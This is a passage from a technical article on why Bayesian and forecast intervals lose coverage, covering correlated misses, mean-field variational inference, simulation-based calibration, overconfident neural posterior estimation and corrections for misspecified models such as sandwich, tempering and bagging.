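When correlation fades with distance, even one region contains evidence of it, because nearby errors resemble one another more than distant ones. Wadoux and Heuvelink's 2023 method divides the prediction error at each measured point by its predicted standard deviation, estimates how the correlation of these scaled errors falls with distance, and averages the implied covariances over thousands of random pairs of locations. This gives a variance for the regional average, and the method works with any mapping model, including machine learning. It would also miss an error component that is constant across the whole map.

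### Error bars for coverage when misses cluster

Empirical coverage is itself an average, of ones for hits and zeros for misses, so the same derivation applies to it. If the true coverage is $c$ and any two hits have correlation $\rho_h$,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat C)=\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho_h\big]} .$$

Misses have the same correlation as hits. Suppose a forecaster issues 95% intervals for 50 areas on one date, 40 of the intervals contain the outcome, and the correlation between misses is 0.3. Coverage is 80%, which is 15 percentage points too low. If the areas were independent, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the shortfall would be a decisive 4.9 standard errors. With the correlation, the design effect is $1+49\times 0.3=15.7$, so the 50 areas carry about as much information as three independent ones. The standard error is therefore 12.2 points, and the shortfall is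 1.2 standard errors.

The normal approximation is rough with so few effective outcomes. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, describe the number of correlated hits with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of a hit varies from one occasion to the next. Under this distribution, with the figures above, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated intervals would have no misses on about two dates in three, and ten or more misses on about one date in eleven. If the measurements were independent, ten or more misses would occur on about one date in 6,000.

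A correlation of 0.3 between misses is strong. If the forecast errors are jointly normal and the intervals have the right width, the errors must have a correlation of about 0.7 to produce it. Errors can be that correlated in epidemic forecasting, where many areas share a national trend. In the soil survey, the errors have a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation between misses of single points is only about 0.001, so misses can look independent even when the errors are correlated.

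Outcomes close together in time cause the same problem. Pinson and colleagues simulated series of 400 correlated outcomes for perfectly calibrated forecasts, then calculated 90% error bars as if the outcomes were independent. These bars contained the observed proportion only 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the quantile and the pattern of correlation. To correct this, they generated random series with the same correlation over time and based the error bars on the spread of the results. The corrected bars contained the observed proportion about 83% to 91% of the time.

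They then applied the method to 42-hour forecasts of wind power in western Denmark over three periods. By eye, calibration looked poor in the first two periods and fine in the third. The error bars confirmed poor calibration only in the second period; correlation could have produced the deviations in the first. The third period had the most forecasts but also the widest error bars, because its correlation was strongest. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) develops formal tests for rank histograms that allow for this dependence, which earlier tests had ignored.

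For forecasts of many areas on many dates, resampling whole clusters is simpler. The analyst draws dates with replacement, as many as the record contains, and recomputes coverage from all the outcomes on those dates. After a few thousand repetitions, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recomputed coverage give the error bars. Because the areas on a date stay together, there is no need to estimate $\rho_h$. With 50 areas, 40 independent dates and a correlation of 0.3 within each date, the standard error is about 1.9 points, against 0.5 for 2,000 independent outcomes. If neighbouring dates are also correlated, the analyst should resample runs of consecutive dates instead. As with random effects, the error bars are unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

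With a single forecast date, there is nothing to resample, so the analyst can only try several values of $\rho_h$. For example, Temfack and Wyse's COVID-19 forecasts for Ireland have one start date and 9 misses in 56 outcomes. Their coverage is 3.8 standard errors below 95% if the misses are independent, but only 1.5 if the correlation between misses is 0.1.

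## Too-narrow intervals from a correct model: approximate computation

The soil survey's intervals were too narrow because the model left out regional variation, but intervals can also be too narrow when every assumption in the model is true. The proof that a correct model's intervals have nominal coverage applies to intervals from the exact posterior, which software can only approximate for most models. If the approximation is too narrow, 95% intervals will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

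### How a correlation of 0.9 turns 95% into 61%

Suppose a correct model has two parameters whose exact posterior is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Correlations of that size are common. For example, in a regression with a flat prior, the intercept and slope have a correlation of about −0.9 when the predictor's mean is twice its standard deviation. The sign of the correlation does not affect the widths of their intervals.

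Variational inference replaces the exact posterior $p$ with the closest distribution $q$ in some simpler family. It is usually much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior with a long random walk. The mean-field version only allows distributions in which the parameters are independent. "Closest" means that $q$ minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. If $q$ is normal with the correct means and with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, the divergence is

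$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac12\left[\frac{s_1+s_2}{1-\rho^2}-\log(s_1s_2)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1$ to zero, and likewise for $s_2$, gives $s_1=s_2=1-\rho^2=0.19$. This is the variance that one parameter would have if the other were known exactly. The exact posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge, and the divergence is large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none. Because $q$ treats the parameters as independent, it cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so the best $q$ is small enough to fit inside it. *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the general formula for the variance of parameter $k$, $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance matrix. This variance never exceeds the true one, and equals it only when the parameter is uncorrelated with all the others.

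The reported standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.19}=0.436$, so the 95% interval extends 0.854 either side of the mean instead of 1.96. This interval contains 61% of the exact posterior probability. With a correlation of 0.5 it would contain 91%, and with 0.99 only 22%. In a linear regression with known noise, the posterior has the same shape for every data set, so the interval's coverage over repeated use would also be 61%.

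Other quantities computed from the same approximation can have intervals that are too wide:

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 1 | 0.19 | 61% |
| $\theta_1+\theta_2$ | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% |
| $\theta_1-\theta_2$ | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99.3% |

The mean-field variance is 0.1 times the exact variance for the sum and 1.9 times for the difference, so the two ratios average 1. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that for Bayesian linear regression these ratios always average 1 over the principal directions of the exact posterior. They also prove that, for new cases resembling the training data, the mean-field variance of the predicted mean is on average at least as large as the exact one. Such predictions depend mostly on combinations of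 parameters that the data determine precisely, like the difference here, and the approximation overstates the uncertainty of those combinations.

A check on held-out outcomes could therefore miss the problem with the parameters entirely, and observation noise would hide it further.

### Simulation-based calibration

Checking coverage requires the parameters' true values, which are known in simulated data but not in real data. Simulation-based calibration therefore simulates many data sets, drawing new parameter values from the prior for each one. Repeating the simulation at a single parameter value wouldn't be enough, because the coverage guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

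1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the sampling model at that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data with the software under test, and take $L$ independent draws from the posterior it reports.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This is the true value's rank, a whole number from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat for $N$ data sets and test whether the ranks are uniform.

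The true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the software's $L$ draws also come from the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to take any of the $L+1$ ranks. A model with several parameters needs a separate histogram of ranks for each parameter.

The histograms have the same interpretation as those of PIT values. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, and a hump means they are too wide. A slope means they are too low if it rises to the right and too high if it falls. In the mean-field example with many draws per fit, 29% of the true values would rank in the lowest tenth and another 29% in the highest. With 100 simulated data sets sorted into ten bins, correct software would put between 3 and 18 ranks in almost every bin. Two end bins with about 29 each would stand out, so detecting gross faults doesn't take thousands of fits.

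Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an early form of the test in 2006, using the posterior quantile of each true value instead of its rank. They converted the quantiles to normal scores and applied a chi-squared test. But a quantile estimated from a finite number of draws can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the normal score infinite, and successive MCMC draws are correlated, which distorts the quantiles. Gelman published a correction in 2017. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues showed in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) that the 2006 procedure gave a false alarm on a simple linear regression that Stan fits accurately. Their version uses ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws. For MCMC they keep only every nth draw, because correlation between draws piles up ranks at the ends of the histogram, which could be mistaken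 for a sign that the posterior is too narrow.

Talts and colleagues then tried the method on known faults, mostly with 10,000 simulated data sets and 100 draws from each fit. To mimic a coding mistake, they simulated a regression coefficient from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a standard deviation of 1. The histogram was U-shaped, even though nothing was wrong with the algorithm. Stan's automatic variational method (ADVI) greatly underestimated the slope of the same simple regression. In a spatial model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, a fast approximation called INLA produced only a slight excess of low ranks. Talts and colleagues judged INLA good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but unsuitable for the same model in a country with 0.1%, where a survey would find almost no cases.

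### Wrong posteriors that pass

A program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the test for every parameter. The true value and the program's draws all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform and 95% intervals have exactly 95% coverage.

This limitation comes from ranking only the parameters, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. Many researchers had thought it inherent to the method. The analyst can rank any test quantity, including one that depends on the data, and the paper recommends the joint likelihood, $p(y\mid\theta)$, computed at the true value and at each posterior draw. In an example with two correlated means and three observations, ranking the joint likelihood revealed within a handful of simulations that a program was returning the prior. Detecting a program that skipped one of the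 three observations took about 20 simulations. When the program skipped one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood still showed little after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the skipped observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly.

They also tested a posterior with the right variance for each parameter but no correlation between them. The individual parameters passed, but their sum, difference and product all failed, and the joint likelihood failed soonest. In theory, every wrong posterior fails for some data-dependent test quantity. But finding that quantity may require already knowing the correct posterior, and a small enough error takes more simulations to detect than anyone can run in practice.

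The test cannot show that the model misdescribes the real world, whichever test quantity is used, because all the data come from the model. A program that fits the soil survey's model perfectly would pass, because the simulated measurements would be independent, as the model assumes.

### Testing near the data that were observed

The prior often allows parameter values that the observed data rule out. Averaging over all of them can hide a fault that matters for those data or reveal one that doesn't. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) instead draw a parameter value from the posterior given the observed data, simulate a new data set from that value, fit the model to both data sets together, and rank the drawn value among the resulting draws. This works because the posterior after one data set is a valid prior for the next.

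Their first example has 50 groups of five observations and two mathematically equivalent ways of coding the model. With 500 simulations from the prior, neither coding showed a problem. With 500 from the posterior, one coding failed on a data set with large differences between groups and little noise, and the other failed on a data set with small differences and much noise. Stan's warnings also indicated these problems, but not the direction or size of the errors. In a model of hare and lynx numbers, simulations from the prior instead suggested a problem that was absent near the real data. Simulating from the posterior was also faster. It took 2.5 hours for 500 fits, while simulating from the prior took 6.5 hours for 250 because it produced many strange data sets that were slow to fit.

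The check can understate an error because the software under test also supplies the starting posterior. In the mean-field example, if the prior is flat and the simulated data are as informative as the real data, the 95% intervals would cover 73% of the drawn values, which is too low but still higher than the true coverage of 61%.

Leaving the observed data out of the second fit would make the test invalid. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, give an example with a standard normal prior and one observation, $y=1$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Data simulated from it centre on 0.5, but in a fit to those data alone, the prior pulls the estimate towards zero again, to 0.25 on average. The test then shows a bias even though the computation is exact. Adjusting for this apparent bias would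 move the posterior mean to 0.75 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.61, making a correct posterior overconfident.

They mainly propose using simulations from the prior to correct intervals as well as test them. The analyst finds how many times wider the approximate intervals must be to reach nominal coverage in simulations, then widens the intervals from the real data by the same factor. For the average effect in the standard eight-schools example, ADVI's intervals had to be about 2.4 to 2.5 times as wide. Doubling their width would have roughly matched the spread of the exact posterior, and the rest compensated for ADVI's intervals being off-centre by varying amounts.

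The repair works for one quantity at a time. In the mean-field example, widening each parameter's distribution by a factor of 2.3 restores 95% coverage for both parameters. The approximation still treats them as independent, so a 95% interval for their sum would have only 84% coverage, and one for their difference practically 100%.

### Overconfident neural networks

Some scientific models exist only as simulators, programs that turn parameter values into artificial data but offer no practical way to compute the likelihood. In neural posterior estimation, a network learns from simulated pairs of parameters $\theta_i$ and data $x_i$ to output a posterior $q(\theta\mid x)$ for any data set. Training minimises

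$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log q(\theta_i\mid x_i).$$

With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, minimizing this average gives the exact posterior. When there are few simulations, the network can lower the average by concentrating probability around the particular $\theta_i$ in its training set, and its posteriors for new data then tend to be too narrow.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often this happens. They compared neural methods and older simulation methods on seven problems, from a toy example to gravitational waves from merging black holes, with budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network to handle every data set, they trained five networks at each budget and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated cases. Sequential methods, which concentrate their simulations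 on one data set, must be rerun for each test case, so they tested those on 300 cases per budget. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was worse with small budgets and sometimes persisted with large ones. Because the test cases came from the same simulators as the training data, misspecification cannot explain any of the shortfall in coverage.

Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks raised coverage consistently, though not always to the nominal level. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, developed two further remedies. One, balancing, adds a term favouring wider posteriors to the training objective. The other, meant for simulators too slow to run many times, uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over plausible network weights.

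*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) retests the standard method and several fixes on four simulators at five simulation budgets, with five training runs each. The standard method was still overconfident on two of the four simulators. Balancing gave wide enough posteriors on two, but was overconfident on the other two when simulations were scarce, and sometimes far too cautious when they were plentiful. A method that penalises coverage errors directly was mostly cautious but sometimes failed numerically. The paper's own method trains against the worst case among data distributions close to the simulated sample, which in practice penalises posteriors that change sharply with small changes in the data or parameters. It had the best predictive scores overall and was slightly overconfident in one setting, a predator–prey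 model with 1,024 simulations.

They also trained on 900 computationally demanding simulations of the universe and tested on 100 more. The standard method was severely overconfident, both earlier repairs fell short of nominal coverage at most or all levels, and the new method came closest to it. With only 100 test cases the coverage figures are rough, but the standard method's failure was too large to be chance. The new method's extra computing time goes mostly to choosing the strength of the penalty. On the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, one training run took 93 seconds and the full search took 1,521.

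When the simulator is fast, the simplest remedy is still to run more simulations. In *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), calibration improved when the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 simulations, although the intervals for some parameters stayed slightly too narrow. Testing calibration also takes little computation, because a trained network produces a new posterior almost instantly. Software such as *GenSBI* (2026) now includes rank and coverage checks as standard.

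### Check the computation before blaming the model

If intervals under-cover on real data, the coverage figure alone cannot show whether the cause is bad computation or a bad model. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about posterior predictive checks, where a failure could mean either inaccurate inference or a simulator that cannot produce the observed data. Bad computation and a bad model need different remedies. A longer MCMC run or a better approximation will not fix a model that omits a regional effect, and a more elaborate model may make the computation worse.

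The analyst should therefore first test the computation on simulated data, with the same sample size and software settings as the real analysis. The tests should include every quantity the analysis will report, such as a sum or a regional average, and the joint likelihood. Once the real data are available, a second round of simulations from the posterior tests the computation at parameter values consistent with those data. If either round fails, the analyst should fix the computation before interpreting coverage on real data.

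Running the planned held-out check on the simulated data also helps. If 95% predictive intervals cover 94% of simulated outcomes and 80% of real ones, approximate computation probably accounts for about one point of the shortfall, and the rest needs another explanation.

Computational error is harder to separate from misspecification when a neural network computes the posterior. A network trained only on simulations may compute a poor posterior for real data unlike any of them, so misspecification can itself cause a computational error that tests on simulated data would not detect. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), networks trained only on a misspecified simulator failed the rank test on separate calibration data with known parameters, while methods that also learned from 1,000 such calibration cases came close to uniform ranks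 on the simplest task. If the likelihood can be computed, the network's posterior can be compared directly with one from a slow but accurate MCMC run on the real data. If the computation is accurate, a coverage shortfall on real data that is too large to be chance, after allowing for correlated misses, is evidence against the model.

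## Fitting the wrong shape: why coverage can fall as data accumulate

More data usually narrow a Bayesian model's intervals, whether or not the model is right. If the model is wrong, the intervals can narrow around a wrong answer, and coverage falls as the sample grows. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a sine curve. They simulate data from $y=\sin x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with standard deviation 0.4, and fit $y=ax+b+\varepsilon$ with the same noise level to 15, 50 and 250 points. Their 95% intervals are for the height of the line, so they exclude observation noise. With more points, the intervals narrow around the fitted line and leave most of the sine curve outside.

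Suppose the points are spread evenly over one full cycle, from 0 to $2\pi$, and the priors are flat. The best-fitting line runs from 0.95 at the left end to −0.95 at the right. At the curve's peak, where the true height is 1, the line's height is only 0.48. The 95% interval there extends 0.27 either side of the fitted line with 15 points and 0.07 with 250, so it almost always misses the peak. Averaged over the cycle, the intervals contain the curve about 32% of the time with 15 points, 17% with 50 and 7% with 250. With more data, they would contain it only very close to the three places where the line crosses it.

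### What the posterior converges to

When a model is misspecified, the posterior usually converges to the pseudo-true value, the parameter value that brings the model as close as possible to the real data-generating process. If $p_0$ is the real distribution of the data, the pseudo-true value is

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\int p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y\mid\theta)}\,dy .$$

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which variational inference also minimises, but here the average is over the real distribution instead of the approximation. For a straight line with normal noise of fixed size, minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the average squared distance between the line and the curve, so the pseudo-true line is the ordinary least-squares line. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around this least-wrong line, but its width does not indicate that every line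 is wrong.

Berk showed in 1966 and 1970 that the posterior concentrates in this way. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to smooth misspecified models with a single best parameter value. In large samples, the posterior for such a model is approximately normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, as it is for a correct model. But its width generally differs from the scatter of that estimate around the pseudo-true value $\theta^*$, so a 95% credible interval need not contain even $\theta^*$ 95% of the time.

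The posterior may not settle on a single value, for example when two parameter values fit equally well. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) also describes simulations with a model that allows two distributions but not a mixture of them. In those simulations, the posterior concentrated on the best mixture rather than on the best single parameter value.

### Wrong width and wrong centre

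An interval can fail because its width or its centre is wrong. When the observations are independent, only a wrong centre makes coverage fall toward zero as data accumulate. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from $n$ independent observations, with a flat prior and the noise standard deviation fixed at 1. The 95% interval extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ on either side of the sample mean.

If the real noise standard deviation is 1.3, the sample mean is still centred on the true value, but it scatters 1.3 times as widely as the model assumes. The interval extends only $1.96/1.3=1.51$ real standard errors on either side of the sample mean, so its coverage is 86.8% at every sample size. If the noise is as assumed but the posterior converges to a value 0.1 away from the true one, the error stays at 0.1 while the interval shrinks.

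| Observations | Noise 1.3 times the assumed | Centre off by 0.1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86.8% | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 83% | 76% |
| 400 | 86.8% | 48% | 49% |
| 1,600 | 86.8% | 2% | 6% |

An error in the interval's centre barely affects coverage while the interval is much wider than the error. Coverage falls to about 50% when the interval's half-width equals the error, which happens here at 384 observations. If the error were a tenth as large, the same drop would take a hundred times as many observations. This is why a model whose intervals have good coverage on a small data set can have poor coverage on a large one.

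But falling coverage doesn't prove that the centre is wrong. In the soil survey, the sample mean was unbiased, yet coverage of the underlying mean fell as measurements accumulated, because the model left out the regional component those measurements shared.

For independent observations, the sandwich formula gives the width that the interval should have. Let $A$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation at $\theta^*$, and $B$ the variance of its slope:

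$$A=-\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial^2\log p(y\mid\theta^*)}{\partial\theta^2}\right],\qquad B=\operatorname{Var}\!\left[\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid\theta^*)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Both averages are over the real distribution of the data. In large samples,

$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{n}A^{-1},\qquad \text{sampling variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{1}{n}A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

With several parameters, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and the sandwich formula multiplies $B$ on both sides by $A^{-1}$. If the model is right, $A=B$ and the two variances agree. In the example with too little assumed noise, the log-likelihood of one observation is $-(y-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant. Its slope is $y-\theta$, so $B$ is the real noise variance, 1.69, while $A$ is 1. With one parameter, the interval covers $\theta^*$ with probability $P(|Z|<1.96\sqrt{A/B})$, where $Z$ is a standard normal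 variable.

Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same example to show that coverage can be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%, because the real noise may also be smaller than the model assumes. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) works through a more severe case, in which the model estimates the centre but fixes the scale at the wrong value. The formula predicts about 56% coverage for a 95% interval, and simulation gave 55%. The interval would have to be about two and a half times as wide to reach 95%.

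### Misfit absorbed as noise

Predictive intervals from the same wrong line can have good coverage overall if the noise level is estimated from the data. With the noise level fixed at 0.4 and plenty of data, the 95% predictive interval extends 0.78 either side of the line and covers about 80% of new points. When the noise level is a free parameter, its estimate also includes the gaps between line and curve. These gaps have a variance of 0.196 and the real noise has a variance of 0.16, so the estimated noise variance approaches their sum, 0.356, which is a standard deviation of 0.60. The intervals then extend 1.17 either side of the line and cover about 96% of new points.

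Coverage varies widely around that average. It is above 99% where the line crosses the curve, about 93% near the peak and trough, and 70% at the two ends of the range. It falls below 0.1% a quarter of a cycle beyond the last observation, where the curve has risen back to its peak but the line has continued downward. Held-out points drawn at random from the observed range would not reveal this drop, because they all lie where the noise estimate was tuned. White and colleagues mention asymmetric residuals as another sign of misspecification. Here, a plot of the residuals against $x$ would show the wave that the line misses.

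A larger noise estimate only slightly improves the coverage of the interval around the line itself. It makes that interval about one and a half times as wide, which raises average coverage of the curve with 250 points from 7% to 11%. The interval still shrinks toward zero width as $n$ grows, because the model treats the misfit as random error that averages out, but the misfit never does. A predictive interval doesn't shrink to zero because it counts the misfit as noise that remains however many points are collected.

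### A survey model that lost coverage as respondents were added

In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) ran a preregistered test of coverage at several sample sizes, using real data from a 2024 Korean media survey with 8,675 respondents. Kim drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and used each sample to estimate the share of people in each of 14 groups, defined by sex and age band, who used services such as YouTube or messaging apps. Kim treated the full survey's weighted rates as the truth.

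The main model was a multilevel logistic regression, which uses data from other groups to help estimate small ones. Its 95% intervals contained the full-survey rate 85.8% of the time with 50 respondents and 81.9% with 800. Over the same range, its average error on the six services used for the main comparison fell from 8.8 percentage points to 3.0, but the intervals narrowed faster than the errors shrank. When Kim fitted the model to the 2024 data and compared it with rates from 2025, coverage was worse and fell further, from about 69% to 52%.

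Kim had predicted that coverage would be worst in the smallest samples. This was true for six of the twelve combinations of method and test. For example, when the prior came from a panel of synthetic survey answers written by Google's Gemini model, coverage in the groups sampled rose from about 62% with 50 respondents to 79% with 800, because the additional data gradually outweighed a bad prior.

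Kim attributes the falling coverage to a bias that stays fixed while the intervals shrink, but does not claim to have identified its source. The bias may come from the model's assumption that the difference between men and women is the same at every age. It may also arise because the model was fitted to unweighted answers but compared with weighted full-survey rates. The weighted and unweighted rates differ by 2 points on average and by 13 at most. Correlation within households is an unlikely cause, because the measured design effect was 0.99. With 100 respondents, the multilevel model's coverage was 68% for the quarter of rates closest to 0% or 100%, compared with 92% to 96% for those in the middle of the range.

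A fixed bias is probably only part of the explanation. If a bias of one standard error lowered coverage to about 83% with 800 respondents, the same bias would be only about a quarter of a standard error with 50 respondents, and coverage would be 94%. The model must have had another fault in small samples. Part of that fault may be borrowing from other groups, which pulls unusual groups towards the average most strongly when data are scarce.

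### Adding the missing structure

A more flexible model can correct both the width and the centre of the intervals if it includes the structure the simpler model lacked. Replacing the straight line with a cubic reduces the typical gap between the fitted shape and the sine curve from 0.44 to 0.07. This gap exceeds the typical standard error of the fit with as few as two points for the line, but only with about 150 for the cubic. The cubic's intervals are therefore usable for much larger samples, but the model is still wrong, and with enough data its intervals will also exclude most of the curve.

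A better fit to the observed range can also make extrapolation worse. A quarter of a cycle past the data, the line is off by 2.4 and the cubic by 4.7. White and colleagues prefer to put the correction inside the scientific model, as an uncertain term in its equations, for example those for how a contaminant spreads through porous ground. Such a term can also apply under new conditions, though they note that it rarely eliminates misspecification.

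Analysts don't always know what to add to the model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed posterior predictive check may give little guidance on building a better one. In *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, Nachman and Thaler (2026) describe a similar problem in particle physics, where researchers often have to draw conclusions from a large simulation they know is imperfect and cannot easily extend. The remaining remedies keep the model and change how the analyst computes uncertainty.

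### Correcting the width

The sandwich adjustment replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich variance estimated from the data. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that this artificial posterior generally leads to lower average losses in large samples than the original when the aim is to learn the pseudo-true value. In the example with too little assumed noise, the adjustment restores 95% coverage.

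It suits problems in which the pseudo-true value is the quantity of interest. For example, if a regression's true relationship is linear but the noise grows with the predictor, the model's single noise level is wrong, but its slope still converges to the right value. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* simulates a regression with unequal noise and finds that accurate prior information further improves the accuracy and calibration of the intervals. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) applies a variance correction to medical trials that assign whole groups to a treatment. For clustered data, the analyst must calculate $B$ from whole clusters, because the formula for independent observations would omit the correlation within clusters, which the model also omits.

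The adjustment does not correct a wrong centre. Nachman and Thaler stress that sandwich intervals still shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and converge on the wrong value.

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before combining it with the prior:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid y)\propto p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta).$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ counts $n$ observations as $\eta n$. With one parameter, $\eta=A/B$ gives the posterior the sandwich width. If the noise is 1.3 times the assumed level, $\eta = 1/1.69 \approx 0.59$. A model with several parameters may need a different power for each, so a single $\eta$ can leave some intervals too narrow and others too wide. A fixed power also cannot stop the intervals from shrinking around a wrong centre. Methods such as SafeBayes choose $\eta$ from the data according to how well the model predicts, but White and colleagues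 caution that tempered and other generalised posteriors can still contract until their predictions are poor.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, uses resampled data. The analyst draws many data sets with replacement from the original, computes a posterior for each, and averages those posteriors. The centres differ between resamples by roughly the real sampling error, and this spread is added to the width of each posterior. If each resample has as many observations as the original data set, the bagged variance is approximately

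$$\frac1n\left(A^{-1}BA^{-1}+A^{-1}\right).$$

The variance of the bagged posterior is the sandwich variance plus the ordinary posterior variance, so its 95% intervals are too wide even for a correct model, where their coverage is about 99.4%. Making each resample twice the size of the original data halves the variance. Coverage is then exactly 95% for a correct model, but only 92% when the noise is 1.3 times the assumed level. *Variational bagging* (2025) combines bagging with variational inference. Bagging needs no formula for $A$ or $B$, but it requires fitting the model many times, and every resample has the same bias as the original data.

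The limits of these methods are clear in the earlier example with 1,600 observations:

| Method | Noise 1.3 times the assumed | Centre off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 86.8% | 2% |
| Sandwich adjustment | 95% | 2% |
| Tempering with power 0.59 | 95% | 7% |
| Bagging, resamples of the original size | 98.7% | 11% |

The higher figures for a wrong centre come only from greater width, and they too fall to zero as the sample grows.

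### Intervals that stop shrinking

Nachman and Thaler make the amount of tempering depend on how badly the model fits. They divide the likelihood-ratio statistic, from which physicists compute confidence intervals, by a measure of misfit $\hat\gamma$, such as Pearson's chi-squared statistic per degree of freedom, so the effective sample size is $n/\hat\gamma$. If the model is right, $\hat\gamma$ stays near 1 and the interval barely changes. If the model is wrong, $\hat\gamma$ stays near 1 only while the dataset is too small to reveal the misfit. It then grows in proportion to $n$, so the effective sample size levels off and the interval stops shrinking.

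This prevents the interval from collapsing around a wrong value, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage. The limiting width depends on how visible the misfit is, which may have little to do with the error in the parameter. When the noise is 1.3 times the assumed level, the sample mean converges to the truth, but the misfit keeps its interval wide, so coverage approaches 100%. Conversely, if an instrument reads 0.1 too high, a normal model may fit its readings perfectly, in which case the method makes no correction.

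In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) derive an interval for the true value under an assumption about how visible and invisible errors are related. Their method applies when the data provide more equations than unknown parameters, such as when five sources each give an estimate of the same effect. Setting sampling error aside, disagreement between the sources shows that the model is wrong. If errors in every direction are equally plausible (the symmetry assumption), the disagreement also indicates how far the combined estimate might be from the truth. The interval is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to the square root of a misfit statistic. Its coverage is correct on average over all priors that satisfy the symmetry assumption, however wrong the model is. But if all five sources share the same bias, the assumption fails and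 their agreement will be misleading.

Prediction-oriented posteriors change what the posterior is chosen to do. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ over parameters that minimises the first expression below, and a prediction-oriented posterior minimises the second:

$$-\sum_i\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),\qquad -\sum_i\log\mathbb E_{q}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

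The two versions differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. In the ordinary version, each parameter value is scored on its own predictions, so $q$ concentrates on the best-scoring value. The other version scores the average prediction. If no single line fits the data but a spread of lines does, that spread can score better than the best line, and it can persist as data accumulate.

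White and colleagues compared the two approaches by fitting a straight line to 40 points from $y=2x^p+1$ with added noise. As they increased the curvature by raising $p$, the ordinary intervals barely widened, while the prediction-oriented intervals widened with the misfit. They also report better uncertainty estimates and less biased parameters in a simulation of contaminant transport, where they combined the prediction-oriented method with a correction term in the equations. This method is harder to compute because estimating the logarithm of an average is less numerically stable and may need many runs of the model.

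A prediction-oriented posterior describes future data well, but not necessarily the parameter. If the noise standard deviation is fixed at 1 but is really 1.3, the posterior compensates by spreading the mean with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.69-1}=0.83$. Predictions then have the right variance, but with 1,600 observations the interval for the mean is about 26 times as wide as it needs to be. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* compares the ordinary and prediction-oriented posteriors to test for misspecification, and offers the second for prediction when the model fails the test.

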